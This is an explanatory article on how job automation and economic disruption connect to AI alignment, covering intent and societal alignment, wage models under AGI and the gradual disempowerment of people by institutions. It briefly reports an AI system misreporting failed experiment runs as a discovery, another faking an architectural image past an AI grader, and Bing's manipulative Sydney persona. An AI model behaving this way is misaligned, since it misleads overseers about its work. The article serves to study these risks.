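# How Frameworks Connect Job Automation and Economic Disruption to Long-Term AI Alignment

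## Why would job automation be an alignment problem?

Job automation is the replacement of human workers by machines or software. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. For a long time, experts studied the two subjects separately. Economists studied how machines affect wages and employment, and alignment researchers studied whether people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Some researchers now argue that the subjects are connected. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, so AI that removes this need also reduces ordinary people's influence over the institutions they live under. On this view, mass automation is an early part of the alignment problem, even if every AI system involved behaves exactly as its owner wishes.

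That last clause sounds like a contradiction, and it would be one if "alignment" had a single meaning.

### Intent alignment and societal alignment

The narrower meaning comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motives, so a system can make mistakes and still be aligned. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Christiano also sets aside the problem of working out which goals are right. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term “intent alignment” for an AI system trying to do what its user or developer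 wants.

The broader meaning of "alignment" covers whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the word for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and applies it to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI. Societal alignment concerns results, so nobody inside the system needs good motives. A city full of bakers who care only about money can still have plenty of bread. The paper does not claim that existing societies satisfy everyone or that they are just.

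### An insurer with obedient AI

Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 people to decide claims and replaces 900 of them with AI. This example and its figures are invented. The AI follows management's instructions perfectly and has no hidden aims, so by Christiano's test it is as well aligned with the insurer as any system could be.

At $60,000 per worker, the payroll for claims falls from $60 million a year to $6 million. If the AI costs $9 million, mostly for compute (the computing capacity available to run AI systems), the remaining $45 million of the old payroll goes to shareholders, or to customers through cheaper premiums if rivals force prices down. Economists track this kind of shift across a whole country with the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century,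 according to Kulveit and colleagues.

Tax revenue changes too. Suppose the state takes 30% of pay and 25% of profits. It used to collect $18 million a year from the claims staff. Now it collects $1.8 million from the 100 who remain and, if the whole saving turns into profit, $11.25 million from the company, so its revenue falls by about $5 million. But this assumes that none of the 900 finds another job. Each one who finds work at the same pay adds $18,000 in tax, so the state recovers the loss if 275 of them do, and collects more than it did before if more do.

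So far this is ordinary labour economics. The loss may be severe for the people who bear it, but the questions are familiar (how many find new work, how fast and at what pay), and so are remedies such as retraining and unemployment insurance. The optimistic calculation, however, assumes that other employers still want to hire the 900 workers.

The tax figures also show a change in who pays. If nobody finds new work, about 86% of the revenue that the state still draws from this department comes from one company, where it used to come from a thousand households. A single department is too small for any government to notice, but a government that raised most of its money this way might have reason to attend to the company first and the households second. This claim is about control, and it is much more contested than the arithmetic.

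Employees have some control over management because they can strike or refuse orders. Suppose management tells the department to delay valid claims from holders of an old, expensive policy, hoping that some of them will give up. With a thousand human employees, some would refuse, somebody would probably tell the regulator or a journalist, and a strike would stop all payments within days. Employees often go along with shabby policies, so this check is far from reliable, but management has to take it into account. Once AI does nine-tenths of the work, the order takes effect the same afternoon, and a strike by the remaining 100 employees causes little disruption. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same across the economy, with unions losing leverage when employers have an AI alternative and socially harmful industries finding it easy to hire competent AI workers.

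The AI is intent-aligned because it does what its operator wants. But the insurance market is now less aligned with its customers, who wanted the company to pay their valid claims. The law still forbids the scheme and a regulator may still catch it, but the company has lost a check that used to work without anyone having to enforce it.

The managers' ability to check decisions may improve at first and then decline. If each employee used to decide eight claims a day, the department produces 8,000 decisions daily. If rechecking a file takes as long as deciding it, the remaining 100 employees can recheck 800 of them. For a year or two, that might be better oversight than the company had before, since a random tenth of all files is a large sample and the reviewers know the work. But the experienced reviewers eventually retire, and the junior posts in which their successors would have learned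 the job were among the 900 eliminated. Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then depend on the system to repair its own mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to take over.

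The insurer could have a second AI check the first. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a similar trial. The centre built an AI judge to decide whether a paying client would accept freelance work done by other AI systems, and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of one model's projects when human judges passed about 6%. It was still useful for comparing models, which it ranked in roughly the right order. But it shared the weaknesses of the systems it was grading. One of them had faked an architectural picture with an image generator, and catching the fake required opening the underlying 3D file in professional software, which AI systems did poorly. Claims work might be easier to check in some ways, since the files are mostly text. Still,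 the result is a reason not to assume that oversight by AI will automatically keep pace with the systems it oversees.

Managers may replace workers even if they dislike doing it. CBS News illustrates this with a fictional hammer manufacturer whose chief executive has known the workers' families for years. A competitor buys robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the chief executive fires everyone to stay in business. A single insurer or hammer factory that does this changes little for a country. The frameworks that connect automation to alignment concern what happens if most employers, including the state, do the same.

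### Names for the possible outcomes

At the far end of that process is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people can do. Some definitions are less demanding. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most" such work. The difference matters because people can move into whatever work AI doesn't do, as they did after earlier waves of automation. If AI does all of it, they have no other work to move into, although people might still pay for some services because a human provides them.

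Researchers sort the bad outcomes largely by who ends up in control and how. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize control from people, usually suddenly. In power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain control over everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society step by step, and eventually irreversibly, as AI replaces them in society's institutions. This can happen without AI systems rebelling or people plotting to take control.

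Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay well off but control a shrinking share of decisions. For example, a former claims handler might live comfortably on a state payment in an economy that no longer responds much to what people in that position want. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

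### How the two subjects came together

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists AI's economic impact as a short-term research priority and control of very capable systems as a long-term one. It accompanied an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The economic questions concern income, inequality and wellbeing. They include which jobs would be automated and in what order, what would happen to the wages of less skilled workers, whether a basic income would help, and how AI could disrupt markets such as insurance. The long-term control questions concern the design of machines. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain that a system pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both help with the task. More modest kinds of control, such as a human's ability to take over from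 a self-driving car, are on the short-term list.

In that agenda, Russell and colleagues cited aristocrats in antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar as evidence that people can live securely without working, and asked what allows such populations to flourish. Ten years later, other researchers were using oil states as a warning.

The two lists gradually moved closer together. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), presented many of its proposals as ways of pursuing the 2015 priorities. It also considered AI systems that serve several parties at once, which extends the problem beyond one machine and one operator. David Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that institutions will drift away from human interests once they stop relying on human work and thought. According to a second framework, the intelligence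 curse, governments and firms that live off AI income will stop investing in ordinary people. Researchers studying power concentration ask whether a few people with obedient AI could do without the soldiers, officials and clerks whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Researchers still disagree about whether near-term or long-term harms should come first, but in these frameworks, when people lose their jobs, they can also begin to lose their influence over how society is run.

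### What AI can do in late 2026

These arguments would matter little if AI were far from being able to do most jobs. As of December 2026, it cannot do all the work people do, but it can do a great deal of it, and the share is rising fast.

The strongest evidence comes from work done on computers. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* (2026) describes a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which more than 1,000 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, used the model Claude Fable 5.2 to write, test and review code for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on a test of legal assignments, in which a model has to find the relevant facts in a set of documents and meet every requirement of a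 brief. Automation of physical work is further behind but advancing. Anthropic's launch material, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), says Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), Ethan Mollick says that "almost" amounts to AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs.

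AI systems score lower on tests that more closely resemble whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with the company Scale Labs, gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges then compare the results with a paid professional's work. The best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and within a year the record had risen to 15.8%. Claude Fable 5, which set that record, is already several versions old. Even a very high score would not prove that a profession had been automated, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

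The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models' output by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements, which the paper counts as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. One model set up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models and again found none that met the employee standard. However, Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model usually got it right on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

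Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. A routine insurance claim, with a policy, a file of documents and a yes-or-no answer, looks much more like a clearly defined task. Replacing 900 claims handlers would therefore take a smaller advance in the models than replacing the managers who set their instructions, and full automation would require replacing both.

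## What happens to wages if AI can do all work?

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than two centuries, and wages have mostly risen over that time. The usual explanation is that machines did some of the work and people did the rest, so each hour of human work produced more. This explanation assumes that some work is left for people. Economists have recently started to model what would happen if AI could do every task, and their results range from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse within a few years.

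### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to perform them. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, only people can do the tasks above it, and the level rises every year. In their view, new occupations don't change this, because they only recombine old tasks. For example, writing prompts for a chatbot involves deciding what you want, writing it down, and reading and judging the answer, all of which people could do before chatbots existed.

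The economy needs every task, and extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Automation therefore raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also lowers wages by sending displaced workers into those tasks, which makes each worker less scarce. The gain in output matters more at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it because fewer and fewer tasks have to absorb all the workers.

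If firms invest in more capital (machines, buildings and computers), the work that only people can do becomes scarce again and wages rise. So the path of wages depends on whether capital accumulates faster than automation spreads.

With the paper's starting values, machines do about 61% of tasks and the wage is 1.40 in the model's units. If automation then advances while the capital stock stays fixed, the wage falls to 1.17 when machines can do 70% of tasks and to 0.62 at 80%. At 82% it reaches a floor of 0.50, a loss of nearly two-thirds, even though almost a fifth of tasks still require people. Those tasks cannot employ all workers, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to what a machine would earn.

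Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios in which capital does grow.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
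| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise in the early years but later collapse, even though the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Rising pay is therefore only weak evidence against a later collapse. It isn't evidence for one either, since pay also rises under business as usual.

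The 20 and 5 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the scenarios are not forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models newer scenarios of "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change up to 2030. In the extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, which would be an enormous shift in four years, but AI would have to go much further for the share to approach zero.

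### When compute sets the wage

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from the far end. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), assumes that AGI exists and asks where the economy settles as compute keeps growing. People or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount that gets done is simply the sum of the two:

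work done = human labour + compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work

In Restrepo's model, AGI means that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work, including physical and social work. That amount may still be huge. An AI therapist good enough to make up for the missing human touch might need so much compute that society would rather use it elsewhere and leave therapy to people.

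The work people end up doing depends on the distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. Suggested examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

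Bottlenecks explain why rapid progress in one area can add little to the output of the whole economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* predicts that such "weak links" will slow the effects of automating intelligence. It gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, although its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Restrepo's result applies once AI can do the work in the weak links too. If only people produced energy while computers did everything else, the rest of the economy would keep growing but energy production would not. The price of energy would then rise until it became profitable to use AI to produce it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so AI is eventually used in all of them.

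At that point the relationship between people and machines changes. In today's economy they multiply each other's output, roughly speaking, and a worker with better equipment is worth more. In the AGI economy they add. If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula for output is

output = A × (compute + human compute)

where A is the output from one unit of compute, and human compute is the amount of compute it would take to replace everybody's work. The reason is that a person who does a job frees the compute that AI would have used for it, and that compute can go to any other job. A worker is worth exactly the compute saved. Doubling the number of data centres doubles the first term in the brackets and does nothing for the second. Supplementary work that stays in human hands adds a third term, but that term can't exceed what the same work would cost in compute.

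Once AI can do a job, the cost of the compute it needs caps the wage. The insurer that replaced 900 claims handlers with AI spent $9 million a year, or $10,000 per handler, so no insurer would now pay a person more than $10,000 a year for the same work. The handlers could look for jobs that are harder to automate, and in Restrepo's model people do move to whichever of their possible jobs would take AI the most compute. But once AI can do that job too, its wage is capped in the same way. Supplementary jobs pay less than the cap. People still do them because so many workers are available at such low pay that automating the jobs isn't worth the compute.

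So wages stay positive and stop growing, while output grows as fast as compute does. The labour share must then shrink towards zero.

### How fast could the labour share fall?

Restrepo gives an upper bound for the labour share:

human compute ÷ (total compute + human compute)

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the lowest estimate, 8 billion human brains can together perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21.

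| Total compute (operations per second) | Upper bound on the labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.999% |
| 10^26 | 44% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AGI already exists, that replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs, that all 8 billion people work, and that only compute and labour are scarce. The 99.999% in the first row is also uninformative, because it is only an upper limit on the labour share, and the actual share is already far lower.

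Still, the result depends heavily on the quantity of hardware. Dividing 10^21 by 10^16 gives 100,000, so on these assumptions all the computers in the world could do the work of only 100,000 people. Compute would have to grow 80,000-fold before the ceiling fell to 50%. Restrepo's figures put capacity at 10^18 in 2007, which implies tenfold growth about every six years since. At that pace, the ceiling would fall to 50% in about 29 years and to 0.8% in about 42. If compute doubled every year, it would take roughly 16 and 23 years.

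Better software would shorten the wait, as more chips would. If AI could do a person's work with a hundredth of the operations that a brain uses, the ceiling would be 0.8% at 10^26 instead of 10^28. If the brain's figure is actually 10^18, the same ceiling would require 10^30. The arithmetic therefore supports a gap between the invention of AGI and the disappearance of labour income, but it doesn't show whether that gap would last a few years or half a century.

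How wages change also depends on the reason for the delay. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and wages in each occupation change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, each breakthrough affects an occupation all at once. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn large premiums for a while, then lose them suddenly when AI can do the last task they were needed for.

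### Would workers be worse off?

Wages can remain high even if labour's share of income falls close to zero, because total income may have become astronomically large. Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before any AI existed. His argument uses a hypothetical zone without AI, where some workers could move and produce what they used to produce. If they would produce more there than outside, they would already be working there in an efficient economy. So their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as their old work.

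Restrepo acknowledges limits to the proof. It concerns workers as a group, so some can lose badly. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs farmland and the AI economy bids for the same land, the workers may not be able to afford the old way of life.

This result seems to conflict with Korinek and Suh's, in which workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay in the example above, mostly because the starting points differ. Restrepo compares the final state with a world without automation, while Korinek and Suh compare it with something like the present, which is the comparison that matters to people who have jobs now. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is 0.50, the same as in an economy with no automation. Workers start at 1.40 because their economy is partly automated, so machines do many tasks and people are scarce in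 the others.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same complaint in *Discussion*, the published response to Restrepo's chapter. They accept the model's main logic but find it unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They point out that in the past, wages fell when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

They also think AGI could have much the same effect even if it could do less than Restrepo assumes. People watch athletes partly because athletes are human, and more compute can't replace that. But growth doesn't require AI to do every job, only the tasks that can sustain growth by themselves. Jobs that need a person may well survive, but they would not by themselves keep labour central to the economy.

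Their other objections are reasons to think the end state is more distant or less certain. Rare minerals could limit growth however clever the AI is. Compute might not keep growing, because the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, although the specialised chips used for AI held up better. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper than automation for decades even if its cost halved every year. If the cost fell tenfold each year instead, the same reduction would take less than a third of the time.

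### When automation reduces spending or saving

Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's model both assume that people will buy everything the economy can produce, and that firms automate only when it raises total output. Other economists have built models in which automation hurts even the firms that adopt it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same public, and AI costs $30 for work that used to cost $100 in wages, so a firm that automates saves $70. The workers it lays off recover 30% of their income from new jobs or benefits, and they spend half of their income on this industry's goods, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that automated loses only a tenth of this, $3.50, and its nine competitors lose the rest. It therefore weighs its $70 saving against a $3.50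 loss, whereas the ten firms deciding together would count the full $35.

They would still automate, but less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last, so every firm stops somewhere. The excess over what would maximise the firms' joint profits is

excess automation = sales lost per task × (1 − 1/number of firms) ÷ difficulty of integration

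A monopolist doesn't automate too much, because it bears the whole loss itself. With the figures above and a very large number of firms, each firm automates twice as much as it would if they all decided jointly. Profits and wages both end up lower than they could have been.

The worst case is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If AI saves $20 per $100 of wages and is effortless to install, a single firm that automates gains $16.50 per $100 of wages, but when all ten automate, each loses $15. A firm that understands the problem still can't escape it, because if it holds back alone, it loses the sales anyway and forgoes the savings too. With these spending habits, the dilemma arises only when AI saves less than $35 per $100 of wages, so mediocre AI is more dangerous here than excellent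 AI. Excellent AI still leads to too much automation in the model, but the firms end up better off than before.

The strength of this result depends on the 30% figure. If laid-off workers quickly found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, there would be no excess automation, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. The basic model also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that the problem shrinks or starts later but does not go away. Of the policies they test, only a tax on automation removes it completely. A universal basic income raises living standards but does not change each firm's incentive to automate.

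*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a slower process that works through saving. In its model, people work when young and live off their savings when old. They consume "corn", which machines and software produce, and "prayer", which stands for personal services that only people provide. Young programmers write the software. Then a technical advance makes software last much longer.

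This helps workers at first. Durable code is worth more, so programmers' pay rises, and pay in the prayer trade rises too as people leave it to write code. The young save more, which pays for more machines. But the old code remains usable, so each new generation of programmers competes with everything earlier ones wrote. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, calls this competing with dead coders and gives chess as the example. Nobody needs to hire a programmer to beat the human world champion, because a program did that in 1997 and still could. As pay falls, the young save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with. If the stock of machines shrinks enough, the economy produces less than it did before the advance.

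That outcome depends heavily on how families behave. In this model, the old spend everything they have and leave nothing to their children. If parents passed on their gains, or if the young saved a large part of their pay, the decline would be less likely or wouldn't happen. It would also be less likely if software could easily replace machinery. Benzell and colleagues think there is very strong evidence that parents are not this generous, and Kotlikoff thinks economists assume they are mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a more recent model in which automation can increase or reduce the capital stock. The stock grows if automation brings large productivity gains, works well alongside skilled employees and makes little existing equipment obsolete, but it can shrink if these conditions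 are less favourable.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas distinguishes two ways automation can hurt production: a collapse in demand and a shrinking capital stock. Demand collapses if most people have no money and the few who have money already have all they want, so firms cut production. In *Robots Are Us*, the capital stock shrinks because the people who would have saved no longer earn enough to do it. The economy then gets poorer even if people still want more goods.

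Automation can also do damage by removing junior jobs, like those lost at the insurer. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) examines this problem. When machines take the junior tasks, people earn less early in life and wait longer for the rewards of experience. Fewer people then choose careers that require experience, so the supply of experienced workers falls. The paper finds that this lowers long-run output when the cost savings from automation are small.

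### What separates rising wages from falling wages

The most important assumption is whether there will be valuable work that AI won't do. If there is enough of it, wages can keep rising indefinitely. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that society chooses to reserve for people, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. The jobs left to people in Restrepo's model don't have this effect, because only cost keeps AI from doing them, and any worker who asked for more than the compute cost would lose the job. Wages can rise above that cost when a law or a strong custom reserves the job for people.

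The speed of automation matters almost as much. If automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse even while plenty of work remains for humans, and they can recover when investment catches up. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, slowing automation would raise wages but sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

Inputs in fixed supply can also lower wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years workers have lost their scarcity value. By contrast, AI that speeds up research makes every input more productive, including labour, which raises the floor under wages even if AI can do all work.

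All these models assume that people can sell their work at the market price, keep what they earn, and keep their property. None of them includes political power, though Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political influence, and that workers might then not be paid what their work is worth. Restrepo's list of bottleneck work includes policing and national security, so AI eventually does most of both. His model counts this as growth, like any other extra output, and has no term for who controls the police.

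## How could institutions stop serving people once they no longer need human work?

*Gradual Disempowerment* questions the wage models' assumption that people will keep their earnings and property. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a peer-reviewed version, *Position*, at the machine-learning conference ICML that July.

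### Six claims and two kinds of steering

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
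3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive.

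Explicit steering is a deliberate attempt to change something, such as voting against a government, switching brands or calling a strike. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it. For example, a government that wants tax revenue and an army has to keep most people healthy, fairly well educated and free enough to get to work, whatever its ministers think of them.

Duvenaud gave some Canadian examples in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He thinks public health officials would have liked longer lockdowns during the Covid pandemic, and that the government ended them because it needed people to run the economy. When New Brunswick had a high risk of forest fires, the province banned walks in the woods but let industrial activity continue. These are anecdotes, and public anger also helped to end lockdowns. But they illustrate his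 point that the economy's need for workers can protect people's freedom of movement even if nobody votes for it.

Explicit steering often depends on implicit steering. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. A boycott hurts a shop only if the boycotters have money to spend, and most people get theirs from work. Voting seems more independent because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but officials still have to carry out what the voters decide, and soldiers have to accept the result.

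### The economy

In most of the wage models, people can always find work at some wage, however low. Duvenaud accepts the reasoning but thinks it leaves out the trouble involved in employing someone. Hardly any business would hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, because they are too unreliable. Adults could end up in the same position once machines do the work much better. A hospital that let a person operate when a machine was safer would look reckless, even to people who would rather see human surgeons keep their jobs.

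Competition then determines how fast this happens, as it did for the hammer manufacturer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that before people compete with AI that works alone, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI. These teams may win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully. In that case, work could begin to drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs.

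AI is also easier to scale than human expertise. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, while a company with one good AI system can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the compute.

The law adds to AI's cost advantage over human workers, because employers have to pay people a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI labour existed in a regulatory vacuum by comparison, which was an exaggeration even then because the European Union had already passed its AI Act. But a company no longer has to pay social security contributions for an employee it replaces with software.

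If people expect AI to replace workers, they may invest less in skills before AI can do the work. Suppose a degree costs $100,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $15,000 a year, paying for itself in about seven years. A student who expects AI to wipe out the extra pay after five years would expect to lose $25,000, and might reasonably decide not to enrol. If enough students reason this way, employers run short of graduates and turn to AI, even if the students' forecast was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to invest less in human skills for similar reasons.

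The result could be relative disempowerment. Suppose households account for $80 of every $100 spent, and AI-run businesses account for the other $20. The economy then grows tenfold, to $1,000, and households spend $160. They are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 80% to 16%. Companies still make things for them, as they do today for small groups of wealthy customers, but most investment, research and construction now serves other buyers.

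This relative loss can become an absolute one for anything in fixed supply, such as land. If every buyer spends a tenth of their budget on renting land, households can rent only 16% of it, a fifth of what they had before, even though their income has doubled. They could rent about half of all the land by spending half their income on it, but that would leave them $80 for everything else, which is what they used to spend on everything including land. Households are absolutely disempowered when no split between land and other spending leaves them enough to live on.

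### The state

Governments depend on people for money, for force and for administration, and AI could reduce all of these.

If tax revenue shifts from households to AI companies, as it did in the insurer example, the government has less financial reason to educate people and keep them healthy. States that depend on oil revenue are the closest present-day comparison. Governments also rely on soldiers to obey orders to fire on crowds, and soldiers have sometimes refused. Automated forces would not refuse unless someone designed them to, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd gathered. AI could also draft and apply legal rules too complicated for most people to understand without AI help, and fewer human officials would be in a position to notice an unjust rule or quietly decline to enforce it.

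Duvenaud borrows a historical argument from Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance. Prussia began to educate ordinary people in the 1700s because musket armies, which needed educated soldiers, had become more effective than knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked having more powerful citizens, but competition with other states forced them to accept it. If military need helped empower ordinary people, they might lose power again when that need ends.

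Rights can outlast the need that helped create them. Many democracies abolished conscription in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries without taking away anyone's vote. But they still needed those voters as workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that rights can survive when a state stops needing people for one purpose.

In the relative version of political disempowerment, people live comfortably under a competent government that AI largely runs. Elections continue, but they change little. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but find no workable way to slow automation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a different scenario, in which robots gain legal personhood, take over almost all valuable work and come to outnumber human voters, so that people have little political power even if they all vote together. This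 would require a legal change that today's voters could reject.

In the absolute version, people lose basic protections such as secure property or the freedom to move and protest. Duvenaud thinks a government might remove these protections without any hostility towards its citizens. If a third or more of the population has no job and lives on state payments, lobbying for larger payments becomes the main way to get ahead, and people have plenty of time for it. A government facing permanent protests might restrict them simply to keep functioning. It would also have less to fear from doing so, because people without jobs would lack equipment like the trucks that Canadian truckers used in 2022 to block the centre of the capital for weeks over a vaccine rule. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that competition between countries would be strong enough to force leaders into such measures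 while people still had money and could organise. Duvenaud agreed that coordination could prevent it.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Stories, habits and beliefs vary, and some spread more widely than others. Until now they have spread through people, which weakly limits how harmful they can become, because a belief that ruins its holders tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex, although a crusade was also a major cause of their disappearance.

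AI can write stories, choose what people see and talk with them about it. AI systems can also exchange ideas with one another, so an idea would no longer need people to believe it or pass it on. It could spread even if it did nothing for people or harmed them. AI also makes ideas spread faster, so harmful ones might spread before societies learned to resist them.

Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a small case from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney, which nobody had programmed. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing likely became training material for later models, and researchers found they could prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. The persona still depended on people at nearly every step, to provoke it, write about it and prompt it again. The case shows how a pattern might pass from one AI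 system to another, but it doesn't show people losing control of their culture.

The fourth claim, that AI may pursue bad incentives more effectively, is easiest to see in online video. Many viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and many producers would rather make something better, but better videos get fewer views. If every producer had a perfectly obedient AI assistant, each assistant would help its user attract more viewers, probably by making more effective clickbait. There is a separate dispute about whether AI that truly follows its users' wishes would also help them agree to stop making clickbait.

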